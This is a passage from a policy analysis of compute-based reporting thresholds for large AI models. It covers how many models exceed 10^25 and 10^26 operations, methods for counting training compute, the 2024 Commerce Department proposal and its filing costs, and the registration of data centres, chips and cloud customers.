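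This trend causes a bigger problem when algorithms also improve. If a model as good as today's 10^26-operation models needs only 10^24 operations in 2031, training it will cost about $260,000, and nobody will have to report it. A start-up that spends $27 million on a 10^26-operation run will have to report, even if its model is unremarkable by then. More companies would file reports, but those reports would cover a smaller share of the models that originally worried legislators.

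This makes it hard to say even whether a threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since more small developers would otherwise have to report. Any evidence that models just above the threshold are safe is also a reason to raise it.

### How many models are over the line

| Date | Models above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations | Source |
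|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| Around mid-2025 | 33 | 2 with numerical estimates, one of them speculative | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | About 30; low scenario 10, high scenario 80 | Epoch AI |
| 2030 (forecast) | – | 235; low scenario 61, high scenario 528 | Epoch AI |

xAI's Grok-3 is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 operations. It came out in February 2025, a month after the repeal of Executive Order 14110, so the order's main threshold never applied to a publicly known, finished model. But the order also covered training under way, so xAI would presumably have had to report Grok-3 during development.

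Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The other model in the mid-2025 count is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as low as half the threshold. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of research findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

A dozen developers made the 33 models above 10^25, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The US states place the duties on developers, so the number of filers there should grow more slowly than the number of models.

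All these counts are uncertain near the threshold. When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. In a check against models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found 22 models that probably used less than 10^25 operations but might have used more, and mandatory filings would settle which ones did.

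The forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which first projects the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the sizes of other developers' runs will be distributed below the largest much as they have been since 2010, and counts how many models exceed each threshold. In the median forecast, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and a single cluster is worth $200 billion by 2030. In the low scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest cluster and only one or two developers keep up.

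The largest runs may not keep growing so fast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000. He thought that tying up around half of the company's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", since it needs them to serve customers and run experiments. This constraint may have less effect on the number of models above 10^26 operations, because a run of that size needs about a tenth as many chips, which more companies can spare.

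The forecasts probably understate how many reports an office would receive. They cover only well-known public models, and they count each large training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. A law that required a separate report for each version would produce more filings.

Epoch AI concludes that a threshold of 10^26 could become difficult to operate within a few years. Whether it does depends on what officials do with each model. A small office could read 235 reports over several years, but it could not test that many models. If the low scenario is right, even a fairly thorough review might be manageable.

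### Whether open-weight projects are covered

Most open-weight projects fall far below both thresholds. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* notes that some older models are still among the most downloaded on its platform, though training them today would cost a few thousand dollars at most. Only the few organisations that release very large models might have to report.

Some of those models exceeded the EU threshold early. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the US one. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B took about 1.8 × 10^25.

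Training compute can be roughly calculated for newer models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token, and only those count. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens of training data, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

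Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is much larger. It has 2.8 trillion weights in total, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and 104 billion of them are active, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The table shows how much training data it and some other open-weight models would need to reach each threshold. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses the active-weight count from a commentator's blog post, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The last row is the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models from November.

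| Model | Active weights | Tokens needed for 10^25 operations | Tokens needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 4 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 24 billion | 71 trillion | 710 trillion |

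If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on about as much data as Kimi K2, the model is right at the EU's threshold. It would have needed ten times as much data to reach the US threshold of 10^26 operations. This calculation leaves out substantial later training. According to the blog post, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and then distilled them into one. But that later training would have had to use several times as much computing as the main run to bring the total to the US threshold, unless the main run was much bigger than Kimi K2's data would suggest. Kimi K3 is therefore probably below the US threshold, and the other models in the table almost certainly are.

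A US threshold of 10^26 operations seems to cover none of these models, including some of the largest ever released, which is reassuring for open-source developers. It also means that small companies fine-tuning these models don't yet face the unsettled question of whether they inherit the original developer's operations, because there is no total above 10^26 to inherit.

It is much less reassuring for a regulator, because these models are good. According to the blog post, Kimi K3 became the first open model to beat every closed one in a blind comparison of coding ability in July 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is better evidence for Hooker's view than her own examples, since Kimi K3 competes with frontier models and not just with older, clumsier ones.

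Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as Kimi K2 did a year earlier, which is consistent with a doubling every nine months. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that the older estimate of algorithmic progress is not out of date.

Open-source critics can't easily argue that a 10^26 threshold both burdens an open-weight project and misses it because the model was trained efficiently. At present, the argument that the threshold misses efficient models is stronger. That could change if open-weight developers start training at the scale of Grok-3, or if a state adopts the EU's lower threshold. Lowering the threshold might not help much with the models it misses, because Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese companies and a US state would have difficulty making them file.

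### Looking at the company as well as the model

Legislators can spare small developers by adding a revenue test, as California, New York and Illinois have done for their heavier duties. The start-up that spends $27 million on a training run in 2031 would then avoid most of the paperwork unless it also had revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had sold anything, and it would be exempt from the heavier duties when officials knew least about it.

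A spending test is tied more closely to the training itself. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. On the figures above, a run that just passed 10^26 would cost $140 million and be covered, but after about a year of falling prices the same run would fall below the spending threshold. On Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, it would never have been covered. Whether the law applied would depend on the rent a company paid and how efficiently it used its chips, and companies would have good reason to dispute both. Outsiders would struggle to check the cost. Epoch AI had to make several assumptions when it converted the operations used by two Chinese developers into dollars.

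A spending test also raises the compute threshold automatically as computing gets cheaper. In five years, $100 million might buy nearly 4 × 10^26 operations. This addresses the complaint that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover everyone, but it exempts even more capable models from reporting.

A legislature could regulate companies rather than models, an approach that the Carnegie Endowment explored in 2025. The law would identify developers by a measure such as their total spending on AI research, then require them to report on all their relevant work. The requirement would apply whether a company distilled a model, fine-tuned it or used the computing power after training. It would also cover unreleased models of any size, including the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

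Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing goes to running models, leaving the rest available for training and experiments. A reporting rule that applies only to individual training runs misses most of that activity.

Under a company test, however, officials would need to decide which affiliates belong to the company and which spending counts as AI research. A large company might also have to answer questions about plainly harmless projects. And the test would miss a small group that does something dangerous for little money. Such groups are rare today, but they won't be if training a model as good as today's largest really does cost $260,000 in 2031. A company test is a good way to learn what the leading developers are doing, but it can't replace a model test for finding the others.

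### Updating the threshold

Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering models above a certain percentile of each year's releases, ideally ranked on an index of several measures rather than on compute alone. This would keep the workload small. Epoch AI's median scenario has 162 notable models appearing in 2030, so a rule for the top tenth would cover about 16 of them, compared with 235 models above 10^26 by that year.

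But a developer would not know whether it was in the top tenth until everyone else had released their models, which defeats the purpose of reporting during training. The authority could avoid this by using last year's distribution, though the threshold would then lag behind a fast-moving field. The authority would also need figures for models below the threshold to calculate it, so developers that the rule was supposed to spare might end up reporting after all. And a percentile rule would cover the same number of models even if every model became twice as dangerous.

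An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model, regardless of its training compute, that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have kept up with better algorithms, and might well have covered Kimi K3. It would also have covered more developers every year as that level of performance became cheaper to reach, which is what critics of fixed thresholds object to. Developers would also have had to predict a model's abilities before training it, and Hooker's review of past attempts suggests that people are bad at this. The final bill dropped the test.

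The remaining option is to review the threshold periodically. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and can add other indicators. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The European method is faster, while the Californian one gives companies more warning and leaves the decision with elected politicians, who may not act.

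The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It will have to suggest a lower compute threshold or a different test if it wants the law to cover models as efficient as Kimi K3. If it is more concerned about protecting start-ups, it can suggest a higher threshold or rely on the revenue floor.

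## Counting the compute and filing the report

A company filing under a compute rule must calculate how many operations its training took, decide which of its work counts toward that total, and answer any other questions on the form. Defenders who say that reporting costs almost nothing are usually thinking of the first task, which is indeed inexpensive. The other two take longer, and they drew most of the complaints when the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule.

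### Two ways to count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use any method and describe two common ones. One is the calculation used earlier for Kimi K2, six operations per weight for each token of training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the six comes from. As a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

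Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both inputs for an open-weight model released in November. Beam uses 23.4 billion active weights for each token, and Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the usual US one.

The Commission's version of the formula uses all of a model's weights because it applies to models that use all of them for every token. Beam uses only some of its 501.3 billion weights for each token, so putting the total into the formula would give 7.2 × 10^25 operations, about 21 times too many and well over the EU's threshold. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text, which takes more compute as texts get longer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*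 (2026) includes attention in its count for a model of about 8 billion weights that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, where it makes up 22% of all operations.

The other method, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieved. Comparing the two methods requires a model whose developer has published the inputs for both. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists several, including Olmo 3.1, which has 32 billion weights. Training it on 6.1 trillion tokens took about 1.376 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

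Counting weights and tokens gives 1.2 × 10^24 operations for Olmo 3.1. Counting chip-hours gives 4.9 × 10^24 at the chips' peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, but this figure must be multiplied by the utilisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%. At 40%, the total is 2.0 × 10^24 operations, about two thirds more than the first method gives. The table repeats the comparison for two other models, using the same peak speed.

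| Model | Operations, from weights and tokens | Operations, from chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Utilisation at which the methods agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 29% |

Part of the gap may come from chip-hours that went into later training or were lost to restarts, but 40% is probably too optimistic. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that training a billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 5,200 hours on an H200, a chip with the same peak speed, or 32% of that peak. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples. At 50%, Apertus-70B's chip-hours would suggest 1.07 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold, although the count based on weights and tokens is well under it.

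Peak speed can mislead as well. Nvidia's headline figure for its GB200 chip assumes that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, the speed is half that, 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so a developer that used the headline figure would double its total. Chips are also faster when they store numbers in fewer bits. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large open-weight model that the company trained in a four-bit format. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so a developer can use the peak speed for any format as long as it measures utilisation against that same speed.

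This guesswork is mostly a problem for outsiders. A developer usually measures utilisation by logging how many tokens its chips process each second and multiplying by the operations per token. Its two totals will therefore agree almost automatically, because the second is calculated from the same operation count as the first. The hardware method is more useful to an outsider such as a cloud company, which knows how long the chips ran but not what they were training.

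Even very small teams can count their compute. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives the total operations (9.06 × 10^21), chip-hours (5,682) and utilisation for a project that ran on four chips. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips will have the same kind of logs.

The Commission asks only that a developer believe its estimate to be accurate within 30% and document its assumptions. McKernon and colleagues, the registry advocates, would allow 10%. The 30% margin is less generous than it seems, because it has to cover estimates made before training ends and matters only near a threshold. Voluntary standards can be looser. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) includes a disclosure indicator that accepts chip-hours to one significant figure, which would round Olmo's 1.376 million down to 1 million, an error almost as large as the Commission allows.

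### Which work belongs in the total

Developers use compute to run experiments, including runs they abandon, to generate their own training data, and to build models only to teach other models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting nearly all of this compute, because a developer could otherwise move compute-heavy work into an exempt category. The Commission counts work that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

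| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count |
| Synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count, unless the data is public | Count, unless the developer got it free from others |
| Training teacher models for distillation | Leave out | Count |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out if it only reduces risk to society |

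Development, including failed runs, can take about as much computing as the finished product. *Physics of Language Models* reports about 1.2 million chip-hours for its 64 final runs and roughly another million for the work that led up to them. *Piccolo* (2026), a report on a family of decision models, counts 647 training attempts for a total of 2.8 × 10^21 operations. That total is an upper bound because it assumes that the chips ran at peak speed.

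The Commission's approach makes more sense if the total is meant to show what a model can do, since a failed experiment adds nothing to the weights. Casper and colleagues' approach is better for finding out what a company is doing, but it is harder to apply because the same research may feed into several models. They admit that some of this ambiguity is inevitable. A very large run that fails is a simpler case. The Commerce Department's proposed rule covered anyone "conducting" a training run above the threshold, so the developer would have had to report the run even if it produced no usable model.

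When a developer uses one model to generate synthetic training data for another, the Commission counts all the operations used to generate it, including those for text the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100.

*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training with purely synthetic data, estimates its own compute from the records of every computing job. The jobs used 16,044 chip-hours, of which 6,144.6 produced the final data and the rest were exploratory. Utilisation was not tracked for every job, so the paper assumes 20% and arrives at 4.4 × 10^21 operations. This total leaves out 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose size is not public.

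That omission probably makes little difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and Gemini generated 133 million tokens. Even if it had a trillion active weights, this would have taken under 3 × 10^20 operations, about 6% of the total, though reading the prompts would add some. Casper and colleagues would accept such an estimate. They also point out that a developer could stay below a compute threshold by paying people to write the data, which takes no operations, and they recommend a separate cost threshold partly for this reason.

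During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and either software or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. This stage used to be a small part of training. For Beam, Reflection AI used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks to generate more than 100 million attempts.

If all the chips ran the whole time, and each has about the same peak speed as a GB200, the ceiling is 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The real figure is much lower because generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units inefficiently. But it may still be larger than the main training run:

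| Average utilisation during reinforcement learning | Operations in reinforcement learning | Total, with 3.3 × 10^24 for the main run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Beam's training compute is far below the EU's threshold when estimated from weights and tokens alone. With reinforcement learning included, it could be above or below that threshold. Even the highest estimate is below the US threshold of 10^26.

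Distillation complicates this further. Reflection AI trained an expert version of Beam in a large reinforcement learning run, then merged its experts through distillation. If the expert counts as a teacher, the Commission's list allows Reflection AI to leave out the operations that trained it. But the Commission also says a developer must count the operations behind any weights it builds into a new model. Whether Beam is over the threshold may therefore depend on whether the final model started from the expert's weights or only learned from its outputs. The same exception could matter for Kimi K3, which is close to the EU's threshold before its nine teacher models are added.

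An exemption this large for teacher models seems like a mistake if the purpose is to find capable models. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek V3, whose reported development cost of under $6 million excluded the cost of the stronger model that helped train it.

When a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model that it downloaded for free, Casper and colleagues would let it leave out the compute used to train the original model. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for instance within six months, because a company could otherwise publish a half-trained model and then resume training with the count reset to zero. They leave open how to treat a downloaded model that is already over the threshold.

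The Commission would add the original model's operations to those used in fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned copy of a very large model could be over the threshold from the start. But someone who modifies another company's model has duties only for the modification, and the amount of compute used for it helps determine whether they have any, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commerce Department's proposal counted fine-tuning as training but applied its threshold to a training run, which suggests that a company would have counted only its own operations. That wording is clearer for small companies than the wording in New York and Illinois.

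These questions are difficult, but few companies need to answer them. A developer at 10^24 or 10^27 operations knows which side of a threshold it is on under any definition. A developer close to the threshold can file anyway, which is easy if the only consequence is a form. Filing anyway is less attractive in the EU, where crossing the threshold also brings duties to assess and reduce risks.

### What the Commerce Department proposed

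The most detailed US attempt at a compute reporting rule appeared in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. That January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it thought were developing the kind of models the rule would cover. The rule would have made the process permanent.

A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same would have applied to large computing clusters. The April 15 notice, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. After receiving the notice, which could have been short, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to correct a filing that BIS found incomplete. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have had seven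 days to respond but could have asked for longer.

The questions had to cover the same topics as the executive order, and BIS would have sent each company the exact wording with its instructions. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop, so even a single training run would have required quarterly emails for nearly two years.

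The proposed rule counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations even when a chip does both in one step, as chips often do. Counting them as one could have halved a developer's total. The rule did not explain how to count compute used for synthetic data, abandoned work or teacher models.

### What the filing would have cost

BIS estimated that the survey would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. With 15 companies, the average is 333 hours each a year (83 a quarter), or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. That is the minimum average, not the maximum that BIS had in mind, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) calls it, because five companies would average 1,000 hours each.

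At an assumed $150 an hour for staff time, 333 hours of reporting work would have cost about $50,000. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the rental price and speed assumed earlier, and more if utilisation is nearer 30%, so reporting would have added less than 0.04%. If the run lasts a hundred days, $50,000 is less than the cost of an hour of chip time. Even if BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten, reporting would have cost $500,000, or about 0.4% of the cost of the run.

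So the defenders are right about the cost for the companies that the rule would have covered in 2024. That may change, because the hours spent on reporting don't get cheaper when computing does. If the same run costs $27 million in 2031, $50,000 of reporting is about 0.2% of that, and once the run costs $1 million, the share is 5%. A fixed form therefore becomes more burdensome just as the threshold reaches smaller companies. Regulators should shorten the form or raise the threshold as the price of computing falls. BIS said it would update the threshold but made no similar promise about the form.

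Staff time is also scarcer than money at these companies. According to the Chamber, a report would need people from computing infrastructure, model development, evaluation and red-teaming, along with lawyers and the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing. Nearly all of them would be answering questions about security, tests and plans rather than counting operations. Officials are most likely to learn something from those answers, so a report that cost almost nothing to prepare would probably contain little useful information.

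### What the trade associations objected to

The Chamber asked for annual reports. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* and a letter from the Software & Information Industry Association (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

All three thought the estimate of 333 hours was too low. CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, SIIA cited its members' experience, and the Chamber said it had surveyed its members. They are probably right that BIS was optimistic, since 83 hours a quarter is not much time for five or six teams to agree on a sensitive document. But none of them gave a figure, so it is hard to tell whether they meant 500 hours or 5,000.

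The associations also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a model or cluster for as long as it was running. CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of activities that didn't count. SIIA warned that BIS might collect so much information that it became less useful, and that the reporting schedule could be especially hard on start-ups. The warning about start-ups is weak for now, because any start-up with enough money for a run of 10^26 operations can also afford to report it.

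CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies. A single method would help everyone, but Casper and colleagues criticise this one for counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches, which they think would let developers hide much of their work. Adopting it for consistency could therefore also lower the totals that developers report. The Commission's method has some of the same gaps, though it does count discarded synthetic data.

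None of the three associations opposed reporting itself. CCIA said it supported the effort, and SIIA endorsed the executive order's balance between safety and competitiveness. This is evidence that the companies found reporting tolerable, but it falls short of an endorsement, because the order already required reports and an association gains little by asking an agency to ignore a presidential order.

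The request for twice-yearly reports seems reasonable, and McKernon and colleagues chose the same interval for updates to their registry. But a company could decide on a run and finish it between two reports. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would need only about 29 days for 10^26 operations. A legislature could solve this by also requiring a brief notice whenever a company starts or decides on a very large run, much as the EU requires notice within two weeks.

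### Shared projects with no obvious owner

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology think tank, raised a different objection, about open-source projects. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, it noted that some of these projects have no clear owner and that many contributors work informally or in different countries. The questions about ownership and security, already awkward for any open-weight model, suit such projects especially badly. The Center thought that having to track and report this information could discourage people from contributing. It did not oppose collecting information about the industry, but it asked BIS to adapt the questions for open models.

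The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had answered part of this when the executive order came out in 2023. He argued that an open-source project asked how it protects its weights could email back that anyone can download them. He also challenged critics to name a hard part of the report, and doubted that a group unable to compile the report would manage the other precautions that a model of that size needs.

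His reply to the question about weights, "They are public," is true and complete, and it tells officials something they need to know. Some other security questions still matter, because an open-weight developer usually keeps its weights private until release, and an intruder who tampered with the training could affect everyone who later downloaded the model. Reflection AI or Nvidia could answer questions about the period before release just as a closed company would.

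His reply doesn't settle who has to send the email. The proposed rule defined a company as any "organized group of persons" and also covered individual citizens and residents, so a project with no legal form would still have to report. But the rule didn't explain which member of a loose group had to file, so a volunteer who wrote some of the code might reasonably worry about being held responsible if nobody did. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, but they leave crowdsourced training to later standards.

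This problem is mostly theoretical at present. A run that costs $140 million needs someone to buy or rent the chips, and that person or organisation can file the report. The problem would become real if volunteers learned to train very large models by pooling computers across the internet, with no one in charge of the hardware. A rule could deal with most cases now by making whoever contracts for the computing responsible for the report and exempting people who contribute only code or data.

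Mowshowitz was also writing before anyone had seen the deadlines. Under the proposed rule, BIS decided whether an answer was complete, and it might have given a project that wrote "not applicable" 14 days to answer again. A box on the form for models with public weights would prevent this. But no form can remove the suspicion that officials will later hold an honest answer against the project. Mowshowitz said he would favour a ban on models with public weights if the reports led to that conclusion, so his reply shows that filing would be easy but gives open-source developers little reason to welcome it.

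### Filing the same facts several times

SIIA asked BIS to align its rule with those of the EU and other countries so that companies would not have to prepare the same information twice. The federal rule never took effect, but states have since added their own filing requirements. In 2027 and 2028, a large developer covered by all three state laws will normally have to file 24 summaries of risk from internal use, eight in each state. It will also have to file one disclosure statement in New York, two in Illinois, and an Illinois audit report in 2028. That makes 28 routine filings, not counting incident reports or EU notices.

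The work is less than the number implies. If the three states accept the same summary, a company can write it eight times instead of 24. It can also meet both incident deadlines by preparing for the shorter one. If the EU, each of the three states and a revived federal rule required 333 hours a year, the total would be about 1,670 hours, or $250,000, which is less than 0.2% of the cost of one large run.

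Differences in what the authorities count are harder to deal with. A company could have one total for the EU that leaves out its teacher models, another for New York that includes later fine-tuning, and a third for a federal rule that applies to each run separately. All three could be correct, but an official who compared them might suspect a false statement, and the company's lawyers would have to make sure each total matched the relevant authority's definition.

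Casper and colleagues recommend that developers report the compute for each activity separately and justify anything they estimate or leave out. They want to keep developers honest, but separate entries would also help when laws differ on which compute counts. A company could keep one list of the compute it used for main training, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, teacher models and abandoned runs, and each authority could add up the entries its law counts.

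## Registering data centres, chips and cloud customers

Officials can't check a developer's compute figures from the filing alone, so some advocates of reporting want governments to collect information about hardware too. Officials could then compare the training a company reports against the chips it had.

### What a count of chips can show

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sets out the case for registering chips. Data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to copy and can't be taken back once published. Chips are physical objects that only one company can use at a time. Officials can count them, look up how fast they are, and deal with very few manufacturers. When the paper appeared in 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines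 that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

The number of chips a company has limits how much computation it could have used for training. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, so a company with only those chips could not have trained a model above the US threshold of 10^26 in that time. A company with 100,000 of them could have, but the count doesn't show that it did, because it may use most of its chips to serve customers. Hardware records are therefore more useful for ruling out small companies than for detecting unreported training by large ones. Still, an official could at least ask a large company that reports no big training runs how it has used its chips.

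A list of chip owners would also miss most developers. According to the paper, most AI development takes place on rented chips, and outside China a few companies (mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) own most of the data centres that can train large models. To link chips to developers, officials would need to know who these companies' customers are, which is more intrusive than knowing where the data centres are.

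### Reports on large clusters

The least intrusive rule requires owners of very large computing clusters to tell the government the location and computing power of each cluster. Officials learn nothing about the owner's customers or what those customers run.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included a rule like this. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), it would have covered clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second and were networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster. Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s at their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, or half as many at their 8-bit speed. Raising the network threshold from the executive order's 100 gigabits probably made little difference, since large H100 clusters usually run at 400.

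These reports would give officials early warning, because a company has to build or rent a cluster before it can train anything on it. Officials can already find many of the sites themselves. *Computing Power* cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023, and most large data centres are easy to see in satellite images. But most of them contain ordinary servers, and the reports would show officials which ones contain AI chips, which the images don't.

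The main risk is that someone steals the list. Cloud companies publish little about the location and capacity of their largest sites and spend heavily on guarding those sites. The paper recommends collecting as little information as possible, using secure channels and limiting who can see it. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed avoids the problem by leaving locations out.

A bill in Congress would collect similar facts for environmental reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Representative Don Beyer introduced with Barragán in June. Any operator of an AI data centre, or a connected group of them, with a total capacity above 50 megawatts would have to report its environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency each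 year. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. It could penalise operators whose reports were more than six months late, though the bill does not specify the size of the penalty. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

Fifty megawatts can power roughly 36,000 H100s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. The bill would therefore cover much smaller sites than the 2024 proposal, and it would inform the public as well as officials. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It should then have a better chance in the House, because Democrats will control the chamber and Barragán sits on one of the committees that would consider the bill.

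Malaysia plans a law with a third purpose, to stop its data centres from being used for smuggling. On November 12 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are operating. Johari said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and re-exported them. He also said US authorities could ask his government to confirm information, so Malaysian filings might help enforce American export controls.

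A data centre that imports 10,000 chips but uses hardly any electricity should probably be inspected. But the technology website Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, argues that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many chips a data centre has from its power use alone. Tom's Hardware also points out that the minister didn't say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the data centres. Without serial numbers, an inspector could count the chips in a building but couldn't tell whether they were the ones the operator had imported.

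### Checking who rents the chips

In a customer identity check, a cloud company establishes who is renting its computing power. The government learns what the company has to report. Executive Order 14110 called for such checks only for foreign customers renting enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, a training run that *Computing Power* estimated would cost at least $100 million.

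BIS, the bureau behind the 2024 proposal, has since adopted a much lower threshold for a different purpose. The United States bans the export of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS said in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents out chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that US agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls.

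BIS released an interim rule on this kind of remote access on November 16, 2026. The rule was due to take effect three days later, with comments open until January 19, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A supplier shipping H100s to a data centre in Japan needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The supplier can't avoid this requirement by not asking, because knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If the data centre won't say how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier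 knows, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

If the data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, it needs permission to serve that customer with chips it already has. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers from other countries if they train or provide models for a Chinese company.

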